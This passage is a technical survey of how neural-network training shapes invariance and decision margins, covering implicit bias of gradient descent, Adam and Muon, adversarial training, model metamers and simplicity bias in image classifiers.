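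minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ lists all the weights. The network tends toward small weights that still give each training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the best solution.

For a linear classifier, this problem is the same as finding the boundary furthest from the training points. An example with a score of 1 is 1/‖w‖ away from the boundary, so smaller weights mean a larger distance. The limit can then be exactly invariant to noise. The 100-dimensional dataset of 2020 had 10,000 training points and 99 noise directions. With so many points, any set of noise weights lowers the score of at least one example, and the useful weight must grow to compensate. The smallest solution therefore gives the noise no weight.

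The logistic regression trained on that dataset still gave the noise some weight, so it had not reached this limit. The earlier calculation showed that finite data always leave some weight on the noise, but it covered only a single gradient step. In the long run, the points with the lowest scores remove this weight if there are enough of them. When there are fewer points than noise directions, noise alone can separate them, and the solution with the smallest weights puts some weight on the noise.

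### Small weights do not guarantee a distant boundary

In a nonlinear network, margin maximisation makes the scores large relative to the size of the weights, which does not necessarily keep the inputs far from the boundary. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved this in 2023. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) summarises their work as showing that, in some settings, the bias of gradient descent leads to networks that are provably less robust than they could be.

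In a setup adapted from Frei's group, Haldar and colleagues assume that the data form k clusters whose centres all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. They found that a perturbation within the signal subspace with a length of order √(d/k) can change the predicted label, which they say matches the earlier result. A linear classifier shows where this rate comes from. To give each of k perpendicular centres a score of 1 or −1, it needs weights of length √(k/d), so its boundary is √(d/k) from each centre. With 100 clusters, that distance is a tenth of a centre's length. Half the distance between two centres is about 71% of a centre's length, so a classifier that assigned each input to the nearest centre could be about seven times as robust.

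The perturbation in the proof is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, so it shifts many neurons slightly at once. The result shows that gradient descent can place the boundary much closer to the data than it needs to be. It does not show that the network responds to noise, because the cluster centres are discriminative directions. This is another reason why small margins are compatible with invariance to useless directions.

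Even when the best solution for the weights is also the most robust one, gradient descent may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two neurons and one input value, trained on a "minus" point at −1 and a "plus" point at 1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0. The boundary's position after t steps is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows as ln t. Its distance from 0 therefore shrinks as 1/ln t for almost all starting weights, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

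Convergence is slow here for the same reason that the leftover weights survive in empty directions. Gradient descent only makes the other weights larger, without erasing the influence of the starting weights. The growth of those other weights keeps slowing as the loss approaches zero. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved the rate only for their tiny network, but they expect larger networks to have the same problem.

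### Learning the dimension of the data

*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a convolutional network ignores noise almost completely. The images come from two classes, each with K patterns, and are divided into patches. Some patches contain one of the patterns for the image's class, and the rest contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to all 2K patterns. The network applies each filter to every patch and adds up the results.

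Zhang and colleagues measured the number of directions in the filters by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix that stretches three directions equally and removes all others has a stable rank of 3, and a weak response to many more directions raises this number only slightly. The stable rank of the data grows quickly once the noise in a patch is about as strong as the patterns. They proved that the stable rank of the trained filters stays close to 2K even when the noise is much stronger than that, while the network's error on new pictures becomes small.

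The patterns recur in many pictures, so their contributions to the gradient add up, while each noise vector occurs only once. The filter that best matches a pattern at the start grows along it, and the others stay small. Even the growing filters barely move from their starting values in the noise directions, so invariance depends on small starting weights, as it does in the empty directions. The theorem requires the standard deviation of these weights to be at most about 1/√d for patches with d dimensions, and smaller when the noise is strong.

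In experiments, the group took MNIST digits from two classes, reduced them to 10, 20 or 30 dimensions and surrounded each with a 14-pixel border of noise. The number of directions in the filters stayed close to the number in the clean digits, while the number in the noisy pictures increased sharply. For CIFAR-10, they appended noise to a ResNet-18's internal representations of the pictures rather than to the pictures themselves.

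This is the strongest theoretical support in recent work for the idea that gradient descent finds the useful directions. However, the noise and the objects were in separate patches, whereas irrelevant variation in a photograph, such as lighting, usually overlaps with the object. The theorem also assumes that the output weights are fixed and that each patch has far more dimensions than the fourth power of the number of training examples, and it doesn't cover networks that start with ordinary, larger weights.

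### Adam and Muon

The results so far are about gradient descent, under which a fully connected network has no preferred axes, as the frequency swap argument showed. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, depends on the choice of axes because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore change about as quickly as weights with large ones.

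Adam can therefore create a response to an empty direction even when the starting weights do not respond to it. Suppose a linear classifier has the training points (3, 1) for "plus" and (−3, −1) for "minus", so the direction (−1, 3) is empty. Gradient descent from zero changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so the margin along the empty direction is infinite. Adam changes both weights by nearly the same amount, so they stay about equal. With weights of ¼ and ¼, the point (3, 1) has a score of 1, and the boundary is 6.3 units away along the empty direction. The full margin is 2.8, compared with 3.2 for gradient descent.

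In a fully connected image network, each first-layer weight multiplies one pixel, while a frequency band missing from the data involves many pixels. Training such a network with Adam on low-pass filtered images should therefore make it sensitive to fine patterns that the images do not contain. Weight decay would not fully remove this sensitivity, because new updates would keep adding to it.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, identify the solutions that different optimisers tend toward. Gradient descent with momentum makes the sum of the squared weights small relative to the scores. Adam instead makes the largest weight small, which explains the equal weights in the example. Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, limits how much any layer can amplify its input. They also found in experiments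 that the quantity each network optimised depended on the optimiser.

Gronich and Vardi's proofs assume that the step size decreases during training and that the relative sizes of the weights converge. The main results cover smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, but not the ordinary ReLU. The proofs also omit the small constant that Adam adds to avoid division by zero. A 2021 analysis that included this constant concluded that Adam has the same bias as gradient descent, because the constant eventually outweighs the shrinking gradients. Gronich and Vardi omit it because it is usually negligible in real training runs, which stop long before that point.

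DePavia and colleagues showed how much rotating the data can change what Adam learns. Their inputs were two-dimensional, with one cluster for the first class and two for the second, so the best boundary was bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a bent one close to the best. After a rotation of π/32 (less than 6 degrees), Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's.

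They proved this for sign gradient descent, a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount. After the rotation, the boundary was the line x₁ = −x₂, which corresponds to two equal weights. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss, but experiments with ordinary Adam, finite data and all the weights trainable gave similar results. Expressing the weights in coordinates along the eigenvectors of the expected gradient outer product made Adam independent of the rotation and restored the bent boundary.

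Muon should behave differently from Adam in empty directions. Each row of the first layer's gradient matrix is a weighted sum of training inputs. Muon keeps the directions in this matrix but makes their strengths equal, so in a fully connected layer its updates stay within the space spanned by the data. Weights along empty directions therefore keep their initial values, as they do with gradient descent. In noisy directions, equal strengths could be a disadvantage, because an accidental correlation could change the weights as much as a strong, useful pattern does.

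## Adversarial training and excessive invariance

Adversarial training can make a network ignore patterns that it would otherwise use. At each step, an attack such as PGD slightly perturbs a training image, and the network trains on the result with the original label. This is meant to keep the network's prediction the same under small changes, but the prediction may also stay the same when a change should alter the label. Researchers call this excessive invariance.

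### Margin curves after adversarial training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margin curves of adversarially trained networks in 2020. The training perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 2 on MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. A perturbation of the maximum length, spread evenly over a picture, would change each value by about 18/255, 5/255 and 2/255 of its range, respectively. The group trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven attack steps per picture and without tuning the settings, and downloaded the ImageNet network.

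| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 98.89% | 80.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 73.76% | 50.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 82.20% | 52.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
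| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary further from the images, and the margins grew most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On MNIST and ImageNet, the high-frequency margins were already the largest, so even a proportional increase at every frequency would have added the most there. CIFAR-10 is more informative because its margins were nearly equal across frequencies after ordinary training. On that dataset, the adversarially trained networks ignored fine patterns that ordinarily trained networks use.

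The training perturbations contained hardly any fine patterns. In each pass through the CIFAR-10 data, the group split the perturbations of 1,000 training images into frequency bands and found nearly all the energy at low frequencies. The network therefore changed most in directions perpendicular to most of the perturbation.

The group also trained networks adversarially on images with low and high frequencies swapped, and swapped the limits on the attack in the same way. The perturbations then lay mostly in high frequencies and the margin curves reversed, this time even on CIFAR-10. But accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 13 to 15 percentage points lower than with the original images, whereas the swap had lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by two points or less. On MNIST, accuracy under attack changed by less than two points. Since the swap preserves all distances, the drop on CIFAR-10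 suggests that convolutional architectures are much worse at learning robust features when the frequencies are swapped.

### How a small shift can hide a feature

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that the perturbations hide some discriminative features from the network, and that the network's bias toward invariance then makes it ignore them. They compare this with a synthetic experiment in which a slight change to the data along one direction abruptly changed the margin along another.

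*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives a two-point example of how an attack can remove a feature from a linear classifier without a constant term. The points (½, ¼) and (½, ½) both have the label "plus", and the attack can change each coordinate by up to ¼. Without an attack, the boundary furthest from the points uses both coordinates, with weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The attack can reduce the first point's second coordinate to zero, but the first coordinate of both points always stays at ¼ or more. The most robust boundary therefore gives the second coordinate no weight, and the margin along that coordinate becomes infinite.

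Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent converges to the most robust linear boundary at any constant step size, if a linear boundary can still separate the classes after the worst permitted perturbations. Earlier proofs required extremely small steps. Convergence is very slow, however. In the two-point example, the error in the weights' direction shrinks as ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

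This explanation does not directly apply to the 2020 networks, because the attacks used to train them limited the total length of the perturbation, not the change to each coordinate. Against a linear classifier with weights w, an attack of length ε lowers every example's score by exactly ε‖w‖. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change which direction of w gives the largest margin, so a linear classifier trained to its limit would end up with the same boundary with or without the attacks. The change in the 2020 curves must depend on something else, such as the networks' nonlinearity, the limited training time or examples that the attack still pushed across the boundary.

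The low-frequency perturbations also have a simpler possible explanation. An attack exploits whatever the network currently responds to. If the network began to rely on a faint high-frequency pattern, the attack could target that pattern and training would weaken the response. The attack would then gain little by perturbing high frequencies, and measurements taken once per pass could miss the brief period when it did perturb them. Training with perturbations confined to low frequencies would distinguish the two explanations. If the high-frequency margins still grew most, low-frequency shifts alone would be enough to cause the invariance.

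### Moving a hundred images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then tested how many training pictures must be perturbed to change the decision boundary. They took a ResNet-18 with 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, picked 100 training pictures at random and used DeepFool to perturb each one just enough to change the network's prediction. When they replaced the originals with the perturbed pictures, kept the correct labels and continued training, test accuracy stayed at 90%.

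The distance to the boundary along the original adversarial direction had increased greatly around the 100 pictures but had changed far less around 1,000 unaltered training pictures. Some increase around the 100 was unavoidable, because the boundary had to move past each perturbed picture for the network to label it correctly, but the size of the increase is surprising.

The group compares this result with support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a few training examples. But the experiment shows a local effect. The 100 altered pictures made up 0.2% of the training set, and a large network may have memorised them. Full adversarial training enlarges the margins of test pictures about as much as those of training pictures, whereas altering 100 pictures did not enlarge the margins even of other training pictures.

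### Different pictures with identical scores

A margin search looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead looked for large changes that leave it the same. They built an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as the picture has values and loses no information, so one can run it backwards from output to picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the output numbers are the class scores. The classification does not depend on the rest, which the group calls nuisance variables.

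They combined the scores of one picture with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards to produce a new picture. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. They could combine almost any content with any set of scores in this way. Their network was about as accurate as standard ones, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 30.43% for a ResNet-18. They also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting pictures until their scores matched a target, and found the same failure.

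Some of this invariance is unavoidable, because a classifier that reduces 150,528 values to 1,000 scores must give many pictures the same scores. A good classifier would still give different scores to pictures that people put in different classes.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame excessive invariance on the cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Suppose each image of a handwritten digit also contains one bright pixel whose position reveals the label. A network that uses only the pixel can reach a loss close to zero, so using the digit's shape as well would barely lower the loss. The information about the shape can remain in the nuisance variables, where changing it has no effect on the scores. Consistent with this, a second classifier trained only on the nuisance variables of their MNIST network labelled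 digits better than the network's own scores did.

As a remedy, they train such a second classifier alongside the network to predict the label from the nuisance variables. They train the network to make this classifier fail, which pushes information about the label into the scores. They tested this on MNIST digits with the extra pixel, and on digits whose background texture revealed the label. At test time they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

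| Clue in the training pictures | ResNet, ordinary loss | Invertible network, ordinary loss | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 73.80% errors | 57.09% errors | 34.73% errors |
| Background texture | 87.83% errors | 73.71% errors | 59.99% errors |

The group's headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points compares the new method with the ResNet. For the same invertible network, the new loss reduced error by about 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. Changing the loss function therefore helped, but large errors remained.

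### The conflict between robustness and sensitivity

In adversarial training, whoever trains the network sets a maximum perturbation size and assumes that no perturbation within it changes the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that this assumption fails on MNIST. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, and a network trained to resist changes of this size will classify both as a 3.

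Adversarial training can cause excessive invariance because pixel distance does not match what people see. A small perturbation to an image of a digit can turn it into a different digit, while a larger one may only thicken its lines. If the limit on perturbation size during training is below the smallest meaningful change, the network may still be fooled by larger, meaningless changes. If the limit is higher, the network learns to ignore meaningful changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using such a distance would label everything correctly.

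They tested this by automatically editing 100 test digits. For each one, they found the closest training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of it onto the original. The first version changed only a few pixels, about 26 on average. The second and third changed each pixel by at most 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 digits in the first version, 21 in the second and 37 in the third.

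The table shows how often networks gave the same answer as people on digits whose label had changed. All three networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

| Change to the digit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | Adversarial training, length up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 19% |

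The last column is relevant to the margin curves because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the same limit of 2 on MNIST. Changing 25 pixels from black to white produces a perturbation of length 5, so many of these edits were larger than the perturbations that network was trained to resist. Its invariance evidently extended further than intended. Agreement with people also fell steadily as the perturbations permitted in training grew, and even limits below 0.1 per pixel made networks worse than ordinary training did. However, the samples are small, and ordinary networks also missed many of the changes.

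One of the networks came with a proof that it would label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically edited digits and 12% of 50 digits edited by hand. People had given new labels to 37% of the first set and 88% of the second, so a classifier that never changed its answer would get the same scores. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same under some changes that should alter it.

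MNIST contains few borderline digits, so excessive invariance does not hurt ordinary test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the networks use "overly robust" features, which predict the label in this dataset but not in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to recognise an 8 in MNIST and is hard for an attack to change. Training with small random rotations and shifts made some of these features less useful and improved agreement with people, though adversarially trained networks still did worse than ordinary ones when large perturbations were permitted. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites another partial remedy, building networks so that their internal signals rotate with the picture, which makes them much less vulnerable to geometric attacks of this kind.

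The evidence for photographs is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a bird in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple. This took a perturbation of length 19, over six times the limit of 3 in the 2020 ImageNet experiment, although random noise of the same length was invisible. They argue that the conflict will appear in photographs once networks become robust to much larger changes.

### Metamers tested on people

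Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes in the same way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used them to compare networks with people. They chose a layer of a network and adjusted an artificial input until it produced the same activations there as a natural input. If the network's invariances matched human ones, people should recognise both inputs as the same thing.

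*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs and summarises the results of Feather and colleagues, who tested more than a dozen image networks on a 16-class task. People could often recognise metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Networks that recognise spoken words failed in the same way. Adversarial training improved human recognition of the metamers more than anything else they tried, but it did not close the gap between people and the networks.

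This need not contradict the MNIST results, in which adversarial training made networks agree less with people, because the two findings concern different things. Tramèr and colleagues studied the final label after limited changes to real digits, whereas metamers match the signals in a layer and can be any distance from the original. Tramèr and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 2020 for an earlier study, in which adversarial training made it harder to find inputs that people label differently but that produce similar internal signals. If a network responds weakly to noise-like patterns, its metamers need recognisable structure to produce the right signals, which may be why they look better to people. The same weak response could still leave the network's label unchanged when a few pixels turn a 3 into a 5.

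The 2025 study *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* suggests that part of the mismatch is specific to each network. It confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable, but it produced natural-looking metamers by optimising a picture for several convolutional networks in turn. Each network presumably ignores some meaningful changes that the others respond to.

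The search method also affects which invariances are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients for pictures that produce the same response as an original, and found some much further from the original than metamers are. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised metamers. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that a network treats one strange picture like a natural one, but not that most of the network's invariances are strange.

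### From a goose to a terrier at constant confidence

A level set is the set of inputs to which a network gives the same confidence for a class. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a way to move through level sets of ordinary, non-invertible networks. Starting from a source picture, their algorithm approaches a target picture of another class in repeated steps:

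1. Compute the difference between the target and the current picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the source class and remove the part of the difference that runs along it. To a first approximation, moving along the remainder leaves the confidence unchanged.
3. Take a step along the remainder, plus a small step that lowers the loss, to compensate for curvature.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen by more than a set amount since the start.

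With a goose as the source and a Scottish terrier as the target, the algorithm produced a picture that looked like the terrier but that a ResNet-50 still classified as a goose with high confidence. The method worked for almost any pair of pictures tried, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although with the latter the final picture sometimes kept faint traces of the source. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final picture, then fell quickly just beyond it. Along this line, the region classified as a goose extends almost as far as the distance between the two photographs.

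For an ordinary network, much of this follows from its usual vulnerability to small perturbations. A picture that looks like a terrier but that the network labels "goose" is also a slightly perturbed terrier with the wrong label. Jacobsen and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, which count as excessive invariance relative to one starting picture and excessive sensitivity relative to another. Finding a picture labeled "goose" near every terrier therefore does not show which failure is responsible. The long path along which the network's confidence stays constant is better evidence of invariance.

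Balasubramanian and colleagues also examined triangles whose corners were a source picture and two such final pictures. In adversarially trained networks, the region of high confidence covered a significant part of the triangle, so these networks were invariant to changes well beyond the perturbations used in training.

Salvatore and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence spread over nearly every dimension. Across 18 networks, these inputs spread over fewer dimensions the more robust the network was, down to about 250 in the most robust ones, which is still far more than for natural pictures. Random noise was also further from these regions in robust networks. In a few classes with the fewest dimensions, the sampled inputs resembled the right animal.

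These results are compatible because Salvatore and colleagues tested how easily noise can be turned into a confident "cat", while a margin search tests how easily a real cat picture can be changed so that the network no longer labels it "cat". A network that responds weakly to most changes will resist both kinds of change. The 90% threshold also favours robust networks in this comparison. They typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to real pictures they label correctly, so the threshold excludes many ordinary examples of the class and may make the region look smaller.

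### What a large margin can and cannot show

A large margin is desirable only where the correct label stays the same. In the two-pixel example, suppose the sign of x₁ determines the correct label everywhere. A classifier with its boundary at x₁ = −0.9 still labels every training point correctly, but the "plus" points have a horizontal margin of 1.9. Their correct label changes after a distance of 1, so the remaining 0.9 is excessive invariance. The "minus" points have a margin of 0.1. With equal numbers of both, the average margin is 1, the same as for the ideal boundary at x₁ = 0.

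The subspace margin cannot detect this error because its definition uses only the classifier's label. Detecting it also requires the shortest perturbation in the same subspace that changes the correct label. If the classifier's margin is longer than this perturbation, the perturbation changes the correct label but not the prediction, which proves excessive invariance. If the margin is shorter, the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction leaves the correct label unchanged, which proves excessive sensitivity. A classifier with a shorter margin could still be excessively invariant in another direction within the subspace, so comparing the two lengths cannot rule out excessive invariance.

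For photographs, the correct label after a perturbation is usually the one people would give, but collecting such judgements for every frequency band would be expensive. The training data provide another standard, by which a network that ignores high frequencies discards useful information, because they help to predict CIFAR-10 labels even if people would still recognise every picture without them. This may explain part of the ten-point drop in DenseNet-121's clean accuracy after adversarial training. But ignoring useful features can help when examples are scarce, since a network may otherwise fit accidental patterns. Modas reports that the invariances of adversarially trained networks reduced overfitting in a task with little data.

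## What the measurements show about preference among solutions

A large margin along a direction shows that a network's label hardly depends on that direction, but not that the learning algorithm preferred to ignore it. Every solution that fits the training data may ignore that direction, or the network may be unable to learn a solution that uses it. Showing a preference requires at least two solutions that fit the training data equally well and a measurement of which one training produced. It also helps to check that the same network can learn the rejected solution when only that solution fits the training data.

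Experiments on photographs rarely meet this standard, because nobody can list all the solutions that fit a set of photographs. MNIST comes close. Networks trained on whole digits mainly use coarse patterns, although fine detail alone is nearly enough to identify the digits. But the coarse patterns have far more energy, so the two solutions are not equal. With synthetic data, an experimenter can build in two solutions that both work perfectly.

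### One flat boundary or eleven

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did this in *Hold me tight!* with 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. The first coordinate is ε for "plus" and −ε for "minus", so a single flat boundary separates the labels however small ε is. The second coordinate is one of −60, −40, …, 40 for "plus" and one of −50, −30, …, 50 for "minus", so the labels alternate across twelve values. This feature has size 20, the distance between neighbouring values with the same label. It also identifies every label, but a classifier that uses it alone needs eleven boundaries. The other 98 coordinates are noise, and a random rotation mixes all 100.

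The group trained the same kind of ten-layer network on versions of this dataset with different values of ε, then measured the margins along the two useful directions. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and was almost invariant to the first feature. When ε was above 0.5, it separated the labels with a flat boundary across the first feature. Test accuracy was 100% in every case, so the switch was visible only in the margins.

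Both solutions fit the data at every value of ε, so the experiment shows a real preference between them. At ε = 1 the network learned the flat boundary, which is 1 unit from each point, although the alternating boundaries would have been 5 units away, so the preference is not for the boundary furthest from the data.

Changing the random seed did not affect the result. The group also tried a weight decay of 10⁻³, but when ε was below 0.5, the network did not learn the flat boundary and training accuracy ended at chance (50%). This check provides little evidence about preference, because the network learned neither solution. A weaker penalty would be a better test.

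### Why the choice switches

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to place all points with the same label in one connected region, joined by straight lines where possible. The flat boundary gives each label half of the space, whereas the alternating pattern splits each label's region into six separate slabs. When ε is small, the straight lines between "plus" points run almost parallel to the second feature and close to the "minus" side. The researchers suggest that this makes the connected solution hard to find.

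The conjecture does not explain why the switch happens between 0.2 and 0.5 rather than at 0.05 or 5, since the flat boundary exists at all these values. The group leaves open whether another bias could cause the same switch.

Margin maximisation, the tendency of long training toward weights that are small relative to the scores, gives a rough numerical prediction. Suppose a network with one hidden layer must score every "plus" point at least 1 and every "minus" point at most −1. Each neuron bends the score at one place. Half the sum of the neuron's squared input and output weights is at least the size of the change in slope there, and equals it when the two weights have the same size. If biases are not counted, the smallest total of these half-sums that can produce a given function therefore equals the function's total change in slope.

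- To use the first feature, the score must rise by 2 over a distance of 2ε, which requires a slope of 1/ε. One neuron can do this at a cost of 1/ε.
- To use the second feature, the score must change by 2 over every 10 units, so its slope alternates between −0.2 and 0.2. This takes ten turns of 0.4 each, at a total cost of 4.

The flat boundary has the lower penalty when 1/ε is less than 4, that is, when ε is above 0.25. If each neuron responds to only one feature, any mixture of the two solutions has a penalty between theirs, so the solution with the lowest penalty changes abruptly at ε = 0.25.

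The predicted threshold lies within the range where the real network switched. If ε was the whole gap between the classes, as seems likely in the group's one-feature experiment, the prediction becomes 0.5, which is also in that range. The match could still be a coincidence, because the real network had ten hidden layers and training stopped after a finite time. Repeating the experiment with fewer alternations would test the calculation. With four values instead of twelve, the alternating pattern requires only 0.8 on the same measure, and the threshold should rise from 0.25 to 1.25.

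Unlike a neural network, a decision tree would not switch if the data were not rotated. It chooses thresholds by how well they separate the labels, so the size of a feature does not affect its choice, and it would use the first coordinate at any ε.

### Networks that ignore useful features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used similar data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to study simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simple functions or features when several fit. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, and a "5-slab" feature, whose values form five bands with alternating labels, needs four.

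One of their datasets has a linear feature and 49 features of the 5-slab type, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a network uses, they shuffled one feature's values among the test examples. If accuracy falls to chance, the network relies on that feature. If neither the accuracy nor the distribution of scores changes, the network is invariant to it. Shuffling avoids the search errors of margin measurements, but it tests only values that occur in the data.

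Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear feature alone. Shuffling all the slab features together made no difference, even for a network with 2,000 hidden neurons trained on one linear feature and 249 slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they were able to learn the solution they did not use when the linear feature was present.

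The group found the same pattern in pictures that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional architectures, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, used only the digit. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when the group trained it to distinguish the vehicles alone.

This preference can reduce accuracy. In another dataset, the linear feature could predict only 95% of labels, while each of several 7-slab features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature and labelled 94% to 95% of test examples correctly. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, more than the linear feature alone could achieve, so they must have memorised many of the remaining examples instead of learning the slabs that predict their labels. A search over learning rates, batch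 sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer. The data have one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 noise coordinates. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem gives the slab weights the same upper bound, up to a constant, as the weights on a typical noise coordinate. The network can therefore make about as little use of the slab coordinate as of noise, even though the slab coordinate predicts the label perfectly.

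### Whether the two results conflict

Shah and colleagues conclude that when all features are fully predictive, networks rely exclusively on the simplest. The network in the two-feature experiment did the opposite when ε was below 0.2. The sizes of the features can explain the difference. In the theorem, the classes are 2 units apart along the linear feature, and neighbouring slabs with different labels are 1 unit apart. In the two-feature experiment at ε = 0.2, the corresponding distances are 0.4 and 10. The cost calculation correctly predicts which feature the network uses in both cases. In the theorem's dataset, the linear feature costs 1 and the slab costs 4, while at ε = 0.2 the linear feature costs 5 and the alternating pattern costs 4.

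Shah and colleagues say that their theorem still holds if the linear feature's margin is significantly smaller than the slab's. The two-feature experiment suggests that this has a limit, at least for deep networks. Size may also have affected the results on the combined pictures. The digit may have been the larger feature as well as the simpler one, because many pixels are black in a zero and white in a one, or the reverse. Fading the digits gradually would show how faint they must be before the networks start to use the vehicles.

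Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. Their theory covers features that are independent within each class, as in the two-feature dataset, and predicts that the network will rely on the linear feature. A ten-layer network did not do so at small ε, which suggests that depth, or the limited length of training, can change the preference.

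The amount of data may matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to a program that compresses the training labels. The compressed file contains a description of the function and whatever else is needed to recover the labels. With few examples, a simple but unreliable feature gives the shortest file. With more examples, a complicated feature can give a shorter one, because it reduces the information needed to recover the labels by more than its longer description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the networks switched features in the same order as the best compressor as the amount of training data grew.

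The dataset with the 95% linear feature is a hard case for this theory. The linear coordinate gives no information about the label for a tenth of the points, so recording those labels takes one bit each, or about 4,000 bits for 40,000 training examples. The slab solution needs six thresholds, which take about 100 bits at 16 bits each, so an ordinary compressor would have used the slabs instead. The theory can still hold if "complexity" means how hard a function is for a neural network to represent, but then someone has to measure that difficulty independently of what networks learn.

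### Counting the solutions that fit

These results do not show where the preference comes from. Gradient descent may favor certain solutions. Alternatively, most weight settings that fit the data may encode simple functions, so almost any search would find one.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, argued for the second explanation, which they call the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solutions that generalise well occupy a much larger volume of weight space than solutions that generalise badly. They tested it with "guess and check", which draws random weights between −1 and 1 until a network labels every training example correctly.

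Chiang and colleagues trained a LeNet with over 10,000 weights to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 pictures from 2 to 32 examples. This network is large enough to fit the training examples and still mislabel all 10,000 test pictures. Even so, the randomly drawn networks did about as well on test pictures as those trained by gradient descent. This held only when the networks were matched by training loss, computed after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard length. Without this matching, gradient descent did much better.

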